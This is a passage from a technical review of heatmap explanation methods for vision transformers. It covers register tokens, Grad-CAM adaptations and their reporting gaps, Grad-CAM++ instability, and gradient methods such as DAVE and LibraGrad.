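They add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The model learns the registers' starting values in training and discards the registers after the last layer. With registers, the large-norm tokens disappeared from the image in all three types of model they trained. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but they used four. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a model's features without labels, then located an object correctly in 55.4% of Pascal VOC 2007 photographs with DINOv2, up from 35.3% without registers. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the figure fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, so removing the artefacts doesn't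 always improve the features for this purpose.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) describes a way to clean up a large backbone's heatmaps without the compute needed to retrain it. In one OpenCLIP model, the paper traces the large-norm tokens to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer's MLP. These neurons are active at exactly the places where the large-norm tokens later appear. The method adds one empty token to the input, copies each neuron's highest activation to it, and sets that neuron to zero everywhere else. The large norm then forms on the extra token instead of on the image tokens.

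With DINOv2, this raised LOST's score from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, the score barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.9%. Simply switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, because the model needs these tokens, which the repair only moves elsewhere.

The experiment also helps to explain Leem and Seo's bright spots. By editing a handful of neurons in a different part of the network, Jiang and colleagues could place the spots anywhere, even in the shape of a heart, which should not be possible if the softmax alone were responsible. They also moved the spots onto misleading words written across objects, which cut the rate at which the text fooled CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the words in the image had nearly the same effect (7.6%), which is strong evidence that a token loses its own patch's content when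 it becomes one of these spots. Leem and Seo worked with different models, so the softmax may still contribute, but changing how the map is drawn does not address the underlying cause.

Cleaner maps do not necessarily outline objects much better. On ImageNet photographs, Jiang and colleagues' repair raised the overlap between the attention map and the object from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. The DINOv2 version with trained registers had a lower overlap than the original, at 33.9%, although it classified more individual pixels correctly.

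Gradient weighting can also remove the spots from a heatmap. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that generate text about images, reports that artefact tokens attract a lot of attention but have almost no gradient for the predicted word, so they vanish from its maps. It supports this only with example images. It interprets the result to mean that the tokens do not drive the choice of word, but a small gradient shows only that a slight change to them would have little effect. Removing the activations altogether can have a large effect, as Jiang and colleagues' 20% loss shows, at least in OpenCLIP.

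In March 2026, Baxevanakis and colleagues rechecked the original findings on more models. Registers cleaned up the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model, and accuracy rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.3%. However, tokens with large norms also appeared in small models, including the base version of OpenCLIP, whereas Darcet and colleagues had linked them mainly to model size. Some bright spots in attention maps also came from tokens without large norms. In DINOv2-Large, one token dominated the attention map but did not stand out in the map of norms. A repair that finds artefacts by their norm, as Jiang and colleagues' does, could miss such tokens.

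Hierarchical transformers also have large tokens, but their contents differ from those in a standard ViT. In one PVT model, image classification was less accurate from large tokens than from ordinary ones (63.5% against 69.3%), so the large tokens can't mainly store global information. In Swin, they formed coherent regions instead of isolated spots. Registers designed for a standard ViT may therefore do little for PVT or Swin.

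New standard designs increasingly include registers from the start. *ViT-5* (February 2026), an updated vision transformer, uses four registers in every model and reports cleaner, more focused maps than an earlier design. It attributes the improvement to both the registers and a new way of encoding positions, so the effect of the registers alone is unclear. Even a perfectly clean attention map would be the same for every class.

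## Class activation maps applied to transformers

Class activation methods start from the score of one class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets different maps for "dog" and "cat". Grad-CAM, the best known of these methods, is widely used and takes little compute. It needs a feature map with a spatial layout. In a convolutional network, the obvious choice is the output of the last convolutional layer, but a standard vision transformer has many candidates and no obvious choice among them.

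### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

Zhou and colleagues' original class activation maps worked only on networks that end with an average and a weighted sum. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this requirement by using gradients in place of the learned class weights.

As before, let $a_k(p)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$ in the last convolutional layer. Let $y_c$ be the logit of class $c$ and $Z$ the number of positions. The gradient $\partial y_c / \partial a_k(p)$ measures how fast the logit would rise if that one value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, which gives each feature map (or channel) a single weight:

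$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_k(p)}.$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

$$L_c(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{ck}\, a_k(p)\Big).$$

Suppose one feature map responds to ears, with values 4, 0 and 0 at three positions, and another responds to wheels, with values 0, 0 and 5. If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sums are 2, 0 and −1. Setting the negative sum to zero gives a heatmap of 2, 0 and 0.

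In Zhou and colleagues' networks, the gradient is the same at every position and proportional to the learned class weight, so Grad-CAM reproduces their map without its negative values. In other networks, the gradient can differ between positions, and averaging it discards information about where a feature helped the class. HiResCAM, a later variant that Leem and Seo describe, keeps this information by multiplying each value by its own gradient.

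Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Deeper layers respond to more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but the densely connected layers that follow the convolutions in many networks lose the spatial layout. They dropped the map's negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target class and located it less accurately.

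On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5% for the top predicted class, against 57.2% for the original class activation mapping (CAM). With five predictions allowed, CAM had the lower error, at 45.1% against 46.4%. However, CAM needed a rebuilt network that misclassified 33.4% of images instead of 30.4%. Grad-CAM's advantage was therefore mainly practical, because it works on the unmodified network and takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer.

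### Choosing a feature map in a transformer

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) sets out the decisions that must be made before the same formula can run on a transformer. It lists six places in a transformer block that could supply the features. The table gives their sizes for ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. The last column, which follows from the architecture, shows whether the logit has any gradient with respect to the patch tokens at each place in the final block.

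| Label | Features | Size | Patch gradient in the final block |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the first layer normalisation, about to enter attention | 197 × 768 | Present |
| F2 | Attention matrix | 197 × 197 per head | Zero in the patch tokens' rows, present in the class token's row |
| F3 | Output of each attention head | 197 × 64 per head | Zero |
| F4 | Tokens after the second layer normalisation, about to enter the MLP | 197 × 768 | Zero |
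| F5 | Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| F6 | Tokens as they leave the block | 197 × 768 | Zero |

At F1, F4, F5 and F6, the 768 numbers in a token serve as the channels, in place of 768 convolutional feature maps. At F2, the channels are the 12 heads, and the map scores connections between tokens rather than the tokens' contents. Wall and colleagues regard F1 as closer to the individual patches because attention has not yet mixed the tokens, but this is true only within the block, since earlier blocks have already mixed them.

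The next decision is which gradients to turn into weights. With $F_{ik}$ for channel $k$ of token $i$, and the class token as token 0, the two options are

$$\tilde\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F_{ik}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat\alpha_{ck} = \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F_{0k}}.$$

Averaging the gradient over patches is closer to the original method. The class token's gradient is useful where the patches have none, but using it adds the assumption that a feature supporting "dog" in the class token means the same thing in a patch token.

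Both options then require choosing a layer, and F2 and F3 also require a rule for merging the heads. For example, if one head contributes +3 to a patch and another contributes −2, adding them and then dropping negative values gives 1, while dropping negative values in each head before adding gives 3.

Finally, the method discards the class token's score and arranges the other 196 scores in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order the model cut up the image. Wall and colleagues stress that the grid is only for display and does not mean that the model keeps a spatial layout.

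Six places, two kinds of weight and 12 layers give 144 maps for one class on one photograph. The raw attention maps often shown alongside them add another 12, one per layer. Allowing both ways of merging heads at F2 and F3 would add 48 more. The term "a Grad-CAM heatmap" can therefore refer to any of about 200 pictures, even when the model, image and class are fixed.

Wall and colleagues drew many of these maps for a photograph that ViT-Base had correctly classified as a soft-coated wheaten terrier. Some concentrated on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. The middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one. The example shows how easily someone could pick the most convincing map, perhaps without meaning to. A single photograph can't show which map is the most faithful, and the researchers don't claim it does.

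### Why maps from the final layer come out blank

The patch tokens that leave the last block, F6, no longer affect the logit, so their gradients are zero and every channel gets a weight of zero. This makes F6 a poor choice for the map, even though it is the natural one by analogy with a convolutional network. The gradients are also zero at F3, F4 and F5 in the last block, because each token is processed separately after the attention step. Wall and colleagues found these final-layer maps nearly blank.

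Using weights from the class token produces a visible pattern instead of a blank map, but the pattern still doesn't explain the logit, because replacing all 196 final patch tokens with random numbers would completely change the heatmap without changing the logit.

F1 of the final block is the last place where patch tokens still affect the class token. The popular library pytorch-grad-cam takes its features there. Nishankar and colleagues did the same in their August 2026 benchmark because it is the library's standard setting for a ViT, and they did not search for a layer that scored better.

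Even there, averaging the gradients loses something important. Consider a single head, and ignore the effect that a token has on the attention weights themselves. The class token collects $\sum_i A_{0i} v_i$, where $A_{0i}$ is its attention to patch $i$ and $v_i$ the patch's value vector. The gradient for channel $k$ of patch $i$ is then $A_{0i}\,g_k$, with the same $g_k$ for every patch. Averaging over patches replaces $A_{0i}$ with the mean attention $\bar A$, and the heatmap becomes

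$$L_c(i) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\bar A \sum_k g_k F_{ik}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM's score for a patch leaves out the patch's own attention weight, so a patch that contains dog-like features gets a high score even if the class token took hardly anything from it. CDAM, the method by Brocki and colleagues that multiplies each token by its own gradient, keeps the weight. Omitting the weight may partly explain why Grad-CAM locates objects well on ViT-Base but did poorly on the faithfulness measure SaCo, though the two results may not concern the same version of Grad-CAM.

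In Swin and other models that average a final grid of tokens, every position in that grid contributes to the class score, so the final maps aren't blank.

### What published papers report

To see how researchers handle these choices, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept papers from the open-access collections of the main computer vision conferences, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened about 550 by hand and found that 175 applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer.

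Of the 175 papers, 101 (58%) cited only methods made for convolutional networks. Another 13 cited nothing, and 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library, which provides code for transformers but no argument for why it should work. A further 18 cited a paper that justifies an adaptation, but they did not state whether they had followed it. Only 26 (15%) justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that justified one.

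Those 26 papers yielded 13 distinct adaptations, six based on token features and seven on attention maps. They differ in much more than the choice of layer. For the Grad-CAM baseline they compared with their own method, Chefer, Gur and Wolf used the class token's row in the last attention layer because it was the best way they had found. Such a comparison tests only that version of Grad-CAM. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer with Adaptive Token Tuning* (2024) multiplies features by gradients entry by entry, with no averaging. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Vision Transformer for Lung Nodule Classification* (2025) averages over channels instead, which gives one weight per token. Its printed formula then adds up the weighted tokens, which leaves one number per channel and no spatial positions from which to draw a heatmap. The researchers evidently did something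 else to get one, but the paper doesn't explain what.

Of the 175 papers, 135 used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 23 used them as part of a system, for example to decide which patches to mask or to give a segmentation model a starting point. In such a system, an undocumented choice can change the results as well as the heatmaps.

Wall and colleagues audited how papers report their methods and did not test whether the heatmaps were faithful. A poorly described method may still have sensible code behind it. They also had to make judgement calls where descriptions were incomplete. They count Swin and similar models as vision transformers, but Grad-CAM carries over to those models fairly directly, so citing only the original Grad-CAM paper is a smaller omission there. The 58% figure therefore somewhat overstates how many papers have a serious gap.

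A paper that applies class activation maps to a transformer should name the features it uses and the layer they come from. It should also state whether it differentiates the class score before or after the softmax. After the softmax, a class's probability can also rise when a rival's logit falls, so the probability's gradient mixes evidence for the class with evidence against others. The paper should explain how it averages or sums over tokens, channels and heads, what it does with the class token, and how it turns token scores into an image. The features should also suit the claim. For example, a map of attention weights is not direct evidence about what the patch tokens contain.

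Wall and colleagues consider it insufficient to cite only the original Grad-CAM paper or a code repository, but they accept a reference to a fully specified adaptation. A full specification fits in a sentence or two. For a ViT-Base, it could read: "We took the gradient of the predicted class's logit at the first layer normalisation of block 12, averaged it over the 196 patch tokens, summed the weighted channels, dropped negative values and enlarged the 14 by 14 grid by bilinear interpolation."

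### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Of the variants, Grad-CAM++ performs worst on ViT-Base, where its highest point falls on the object less often than a random point does. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM++* (2017) for photographs in which Grad-CAM misses some of several similar objects or covers only part of an object. They illustrate the cause with three feature maps that respond in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM weights the maps by 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest feature nearly vanishes from the heatmap.

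Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. With $Y$ for the class score, the weight of feature map $k$ is

$$w_{ck} = \sum_p \beta_k(p)\,\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_k(p)}\right), \qquad \beta_k(p) = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial a_k(p)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial a_k(p)^2} + \sum_q a_k(q)\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{\partial a_k(p)^3}}.$$

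The derivation assumes that the score is a weighted sum of pooled feature maps, as in Zhou and colleagues' networks. For a purely linear score, though, the higher derivatives are all zero and the fraction is undefined. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore take $Y$ to be the exponential of the logit. If the layers above the feature map are linear or use ReLU, the second and third derivatives are $Y$ times $g^2$ and $g^3$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient of the logit. The fraction then shrinks to

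$$\beta_k(p) = \frac{1}{2 + g\,S_k}, \qquad S_k = \sum_q a_k(q).$$

A feature map with a large total $S_k$ gets a smaller coefficient, which keeps it from dominating the others. In the example, the weights become 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, apart from a common factor.

This division is safe in a ReLU network because feature values are never negative and positions with a negative gradient drop out, so the denominator is always at least 2. Transformer features can be negative, so the denominator can be close to zero. With $g = 0.1$ and $S_k = -19.9$, the coefficient is 100, but if slight noise in the image changes $S_k$ to −20.1, the coefficient becomes −100. The short formula is also no longer a correct simplification of the long one, because transformers contain softmax and other curved functions.

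In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure of Grad-CAM++ to the same denominator but give a different reason why it approaches zero. They argue that the softmax alone can't explain why only Grad-CAM++ fails, since the gradients in Grad-CAM pass through the same softmax. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which lets their fluctuations cancel. Grad-CAM++ divides by a sum of higher derivatives. When every token interacts with every other, this sum has many terms of both signs, which can cancel to almost nothing. When attention is limited to small windows, the sum should have few terms and stay well above zero.

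A rerun of both methods on 100 images used the same code for everything except the weights, which rules out a difference elsewhere in the code, such as a missing normalisation step. The table shows the median Max-Sensitivity, where lower is more stable, and how often Grad-CAM++ produced a constant, uninformative map.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Constant Grad-CAM++ maps (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
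| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0 |
| ViT-Base | 0.24 | 2.03 | 12 |
| Swin | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| PVTv2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| MaxViT | 0.25 | 0.77 | 78 |
| MobileViTv2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 10 |

The instability on ViT-Base is real, but the explanation that attention couples the positions fits the other backbones less well. PVTv2 is perfectly stable, even though each of its tokens attends to a condensed form of the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues incorrectly treat this attention as local. On MaxViT, they took the features from the final grid, after the last attention layer, so the derivatives pass only through the classifier head and attention can't be what couples the positions.

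Negative features might explain MaxViT's behavior better. Even with positive weights, they can make the weighted sum negative everywhere, so the final ReLU leaves an empty map. But this explanation is also incomplete, since Swin and PVTv2 can have negative features too and remain stable. Perhaps $g\,S_k$ stays small in those models. The denominators on each backbone would settle the question, but the benchmark doesn't report them.

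Grad-CAM++ performs about as well as Grad-CAM on Swin and PVTv2 but much worse on ViT-Base and MaxViT, so there is little reason to use it on a transformer.

### Why Grad-CAM misses the object on EfficientViT

Plain Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, the family with linear attention. Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 by 7 final map in their benchmark and attributed the failure to the map's flatness, while the *HiLRP* paper, with the same lead author, reports that no such map exists. *HiLRP* also reports a nearly uniform heatmap, while the benchmark reports a sharp peak in the wrong place, often in a corner or the background. The benchmark's sparseness scores support the sharp peak, since Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.46 on Swin, and a uniform map would score close to zero.

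A sharp heatmap can come from flat features because of the way the method rescales its output. Split each feature into its average over the grid and its deviation from that average, $a_k(p) = \bar a_k + d_k(p)$. The weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_k \alpha_{ck}\,\bar a_k + \sum_k \alpha_{ck}\, d_k(p).$$

The left term is the same everywhere, so it contains no information about location. If the deviations are small, the sum might range only from 10.0 to 10.3. Heatmap software normally stretches that range to run from 0 to 1, which gives the map as much contrast as one whose values ranged from 0 to 10. The peak can then reflect any small irregularity, including one at the image border.

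The evidence for flatness is thin, though. It comes from 20 images and concerns the energy of the features, their overall strength at each position. Two positions can have equal energy but different contents, so a flat energy map doesn't prove that the features contain no information about the object's location.

EfficientViT-B2 does seem to rely on the object, since SmoothGrad, which uses gradients at the input pixels, located objects far better than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM's failure is therefore more likely to come from the final feature map, or from how Grad-CAM uses it, than from the model's prediction. An earlier layer might give a better map, but the benchmark tested only the final one. The failure is less severe on the smaller EfficientViT-B1, where Grad-CAM scored 0.70 on the Pointing Game and put 39% of its energy on the object, about twice the share of a uniform map. Two model sizes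 are too few to tell whether size explains the difference.

### When Grad-CAM is still a good choice

There is a fairly strong case for keeping Grad-CAM on models with softmax attention. Computing a map takes a few hundredths of a second, so an auditor can go through thousands of images. Grad-CAM also localises well on most of these models, and Nishankar and colleagues recommend it as the low-compute default for all models except those with linear attention.

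Its maps also agree reasonably well with the model's behaviour when parts of the image are missing. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.45 with Shapley values on PVTv2, against 0.28 for integrated gradients, the best of the three gradient methods they compared. The pattern was the same on Swin. These results matter more than the near-perfect Pointing Game scores.

Grad-CAM also distinguishes between classes. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues showed that two older methods with pixel-level detail gave nearly identical maps for both animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted the correct animal for each class. They then multiplied Grad-CAM maps by pixel-level maps, which brought out details such as the stripes of a tiger cat.

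The main remaining limitation is resolution. Swin, PVTv2 and MaxViT all end in a 7 by 7 grid, and enlarging it to 224 by 224 pixels turns each cell into a square 32 pixels wide. This enlargement, rather than Swin's attention windows, causes the square blocks in the heatmaps, since Nishankar and colleagues found them just as clearly on PVTv2, which has no shifted windows. Each cell covers 2% of the image. In the collapsed-lung X-rays that Cedro and Chlebus used, the outlined area averages 1.4% of the image, so even a perfect Grad-CAM map on these backbones could only roughly locate it.

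## Gradients with respect to the image

Grad-CAM computes gradients with respect to a small feature map deep in the network, so its heatmaps are coarse. Computing them with respect to the image instead gives every pixel its own score. This works on any differentiable model, including the linear-attention models on which Grad-CAM fails. On transformers, though, the maps are often noisy and show a grid pattern.

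### Four ways to use the gradient

For a class score $f$ and an image $x$, the plain gradient map is $\left|\partial f/\partial x\right|$. It measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. If $f = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the two pixels have values 0.1 and 10, the map's value is thirty times larger at $x_1$ than at $x_2$, even though $x_1$ contributes 0.3 to the score and $x_2$ contributes 1.

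Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, $x \odot \nabla f(x)$, which gives 0.3 and 1 in this example. For a nonlinear function, these products don't necessarily add up to the score.

Both methods fail when the score has levelled off. Gradients often vanish when a score is near its maximum, as Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) note in *Saliency Strikes Back*. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$. The input clearly produced the output of 1, but the slope there is zero. Integrated Gradients repairs this by collecting gradients along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image:

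$$\text{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

With $x' = 0$, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full difference between the scores of the two inputs.

In theory, the values always add up to that difference, but software approximates the integral in a few dozen steps, and on transformers the total can be far off. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) used 50 steps on seven mostly large models and found an average error of 6.2, not much better than the 8.3 of Input × Gradient. The straight line may also be a poor route for images, because it fades in broad shapes and fine texture at the same rate. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), the two can affect the gradients differently, and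 its method brings in the main structures of the image first.

SmoothGrad addresses instability instead. Two images that look identical can have quite different gradients, so it averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the image with random noise $\epsilon_n$ added:

$$\text{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_n).$$

Fluctuations that differ from copy to copy largely cancel.

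### Where the grid and the noise come from

The grid starts with the patch embedding, the learned linear map $E$ that turns a patch into a token. The gradient at the pixels of patch $i$ is $E^\top g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at its token. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens, so the gradient map can change abruptly there. In most convolutional networks, the filters overlap, which ties the gradients of neighbouring pixels together.

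*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two ResNets with a ViT-Base, using gradient maps that show how a training image relates to a test image. The ViT's maps consistently showed the patches, even after averaging over 20 noisy copies. Noise doesn't move the patch borders, so averaging over noisy copies can't be expected to remove them.

Attention then adds contrast between patches. When a layer gives a token a large weight, the gradient grows at all 256 pixel positions of its patch. Nishankar and colleagues warn that on Swin, which computes attention within windows, the maps can also show traces of the window borders.

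Much of the noise comes from multiplications in which both factors depend on the input. Suppose a layer computes $y = a(x)\,x$, where the gate $a(x) = \text{sigmoid}(20(x - 1))$ switches from 0 to 1 around $x = 1$. By the product rule,

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = a(x) + a'(x)\,x.$$

At $x = 1$, the gate is 0.5 and its slope is 5, so the derivative is $0.5 + 5 = 5.5$. The layer multiplies its input by only 0.5, and the other 5 comes from how quickly that multiplier changes. Between $x = 0.8$ and $x = 1.2$, the derivative climbs from 0.3 to about 5.5 and then falls to 1.4, while the multiplier rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.98.

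Transformers contain many such products. Attention multiplies values by weights computed from the same tokens, layer normalisation divides a token by its own standard deviation, and the usual activation function, GELU, multiplies its input by a gate that depends on that input.

### How DAVE splits the derivative

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) base their method, *DAVE*, on this split. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear map that depends on the input and $B$ is a constant. Its derivative is

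$$DF = L(X) + \big(DL(X)(\cdot)\big)X.$$

They call $L(X)$ the effective transformation and the rest the operator variation. For attention, $L(X)$ applies the current attention weights and the learned value and output maps. For an ordinary linear layer, $L$ is fixed and the operator variation is zero.

DAVE discards the operator variation by treating attention weights, normalisation factors and gates as constants in the backward pass, while leaving the forward pass unchanged. Relevance propagation also has a rule that holds attention and normalisation fixed. Multiplying the effective transformations of all layers gives a single matrix $W(X)$ that describes how the network maps this image to the class score, apart from the biases.

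This still leaves the grid, so DAVE averages over small movements. It flips, shifts or rotates the image, computes $W$, and then moves the result back. A pattern tied to the object returns to the same place each time, while a pattern tied to the patch grid lands somewhere else and fades from the average. The shifts reach 10% of the image's width or height and the rotations 20 degrees, a range in which the models' predictions changed little. DAVE adds noise to each copy as well, and finally multiplies the average by the image:

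$$\text{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \epsilon))\big)\Big] \odot X,$$

where $\tau$ is the random movement and $\epsilon$ the noise. A map takes 50 samples, each with a forward and a backward pass, and more samples did not improve the scores.

The noise can be large. For ordinary transformers, Wróbel and colleagues mix image and noise in varying proportions, at the extreme multiplying the image by 0.5 and the noise by 0.87. Part of the average therefore describes how the model handles badly corrupted images.

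The DAVE paper tests the method on four base-size transformers, including a DINO model with a linear classifier added. The first test uses a 2 by 2 grid of photographs from different classes and measures the share of positive scores for one class that falls on the right photograph, where chance is 25%. The second measures the share of positive scores that falls inside the object's bounding box. The table gives selected results in per cent.

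| Method | Grid: ViT-Base | Grid: DeiT III | Grid: DINO | Box: ViT-Base | Box: DeiT III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 32.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 67.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 56.0 | 68.1 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| Relevance method of Chefer and colleagues | 55.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
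| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.6 | 82.4 |

The older gradient methods score barely above chance on the grid test, while DAVE comes first on every model. Its lead is large on DeiT III but under two points on ViT-Base and DINO. DAVE also improves the built-in explanations of B-cos networks, which are designed to be explainable.

The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Wróbel and colleagues removed pixels starting with the least important and plotted the class probability, which fell most slowly when DAVE ranked the pixels. A map can do well on this test just by ranking the background as least important. Removing the most important pixels first would have tested whether the highlighted details matter. Wróbel and colleagues also use example images rather than scores to show what each of DAVE's steps contributes.

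### How LibraGrad rebalances the gradient

LibraGrad, published over a year earlier, makes almost the same change to the backward pass for a different reason. Mehri and colleagues start from the requirement that Input × Gradient, summed over a network's inputs and all its biases, equal the score. They prove that this holds for classical convolutional networks with ReLU and show that several transformer operations break it.

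The sum of the scores measures how fast an output grows when everything that feeds it is scaled up together. Raising both factors of a product by 1% raises the product by about 2%, so the method counts a product twice. Scaling the numerator and denominator of a fraction by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so its scores add up to zero. Layer normalisation likewise ignores a token's scale, so the scores through it add up to practically zero, however much information passes through it.

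LibraGrad corrects each case in the backward pass:

- In attention, the gradient flows only through the values, and the attention weights count as constants.
- In layer normalisation, the divisor counts as a constant.
- In GELU and similar activations, the gate counts as a constant.
- Where a network multiplies two learned branches, each branch keeps half of its gradient.

In the example with the gate, Input × Gradient assigns 5.5 to an output of 0.5, but it assigns exactly 0.5 when the gate is held constant.

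The correction adds no computation and works with any method that uses gradients. One of these is FullGrad+, which sums the Input × Gradient maps of every layer and the bias contributions. The table gives averages over the same seven models. Higher is better for both average precision and this version of the deletion score.

| Method | Deletion | Deletion with LibraGrad | Average precision | Average precision with LibraGrad |
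|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 25.4 | – | 38.3 | – |
| Input × Gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| ATTCAT | 43.4 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 62.4 |
| Generic method of Chefer and colleagues (six models) | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

These gains are large, but not quite as universal as the paper claims. On bone X-rays, LibraGrad lowered the deletion score of Input × Gradient from 25.5 to 21.6, and on DeiT III it lowered the average precision of one Grad-CAM variant from 60.3 to 46.7.

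The correction for layer normalisation had the largest effect. On the EVA model, FullGrad+ had a deletion score of 71.7 with all corrections and 49.9 without this one, close to the uncorrected method's 48.0. Leaving out the correction for the activation function made almost no difference.

The best maps in the table combine gradients from inside the network. With gradients at the image itself, the correction helps less on some models. On ImageNet photographs, it raised the deletion score of Input × Gradient from 32.3 to 64.1 on the EVA model, but only from 34.4 to 38.6 on ViT-Base, where a random map gets 26.5. On a standard ViT, corrected Input × Gradient is the same computation as DAVE without averaging. Much of DAVE's advantage on ViT-Base therefore probably comes from averaging, but DAVE's experiments do not compare it directly with LibraGrad.

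Both methods hold the gates constant, so they miss any effect an input has through the gates. If $y = a(x)\,z$, the input $x$ can switch the output on or off, but it gets no credit when $a$ is held constant. Similarly, a token gets no credit if it affects a prediction only by steering attention towards another token. Averaging over noisy or shifted copies can't restore the credit, because $x$ gets zero in each of them. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), who use unmodified gradients in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, warn that altered backward passes like these need careful interpretation.

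### Whether smoother maps are more faithful

SmoothGrad and DAVE both raise the concern that averaging makes maps look better without making them more faithful. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the gradient. Under that definition the concern is correct, because the plain gradient is already perfectly faithful and smoothing can only make it less so. But the definition covers only tiny changes to the image, and an auditor may want to know the effect of a large one, such as removing a logo.

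Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) support this objection in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in how smooth their activation function was, and the networks with smoother activations had smoother gradients. The grain in a map can therefore reflect how abruptly the network responds to fine detail. In that case, SmoothGrad describes a smoother network than the one being explained.

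They estimate the resulting gap from how much a method changes the map's average spatial frequency. SmoothGrad changed it by about 6% on a ResNet-50 and by less than 1% on a ViT-Base. The small change on the ViT is weak evidence that the gap is small, because two maps can have the same average spatial frequency and highlight different places.

Muzellec and colleagues found evidence in favour of smoothing. They removed the high frequencies from gradients and used the filtered gradients to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were almost as good as with the full gradients, and far better than with shuffled ones. On a ResNet-50, filtering raised the plain gradient's insertion score minus its deletion score from 0.18 to 0.28, though they had chosen the filter's strength to maximise this measure on different images. The gradients of an untrained ResNet-50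 had similar high frequencies. The researchers trace these mainly to max-pooling, which shrinks feature maps, rather than to anything the network had learned.

The benefit was smaller on a ViT. Muzellec and colleagues suggest this is because transformers lack pooling and striding (moving a filter several pixels at a time). However, the patch embedding is a filter that moves 16 pixels at a time, so this can't be the whole reason.

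*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, smoothing makes an explanation both more stable and more faithful. A large transformer may not meet those assumptions.

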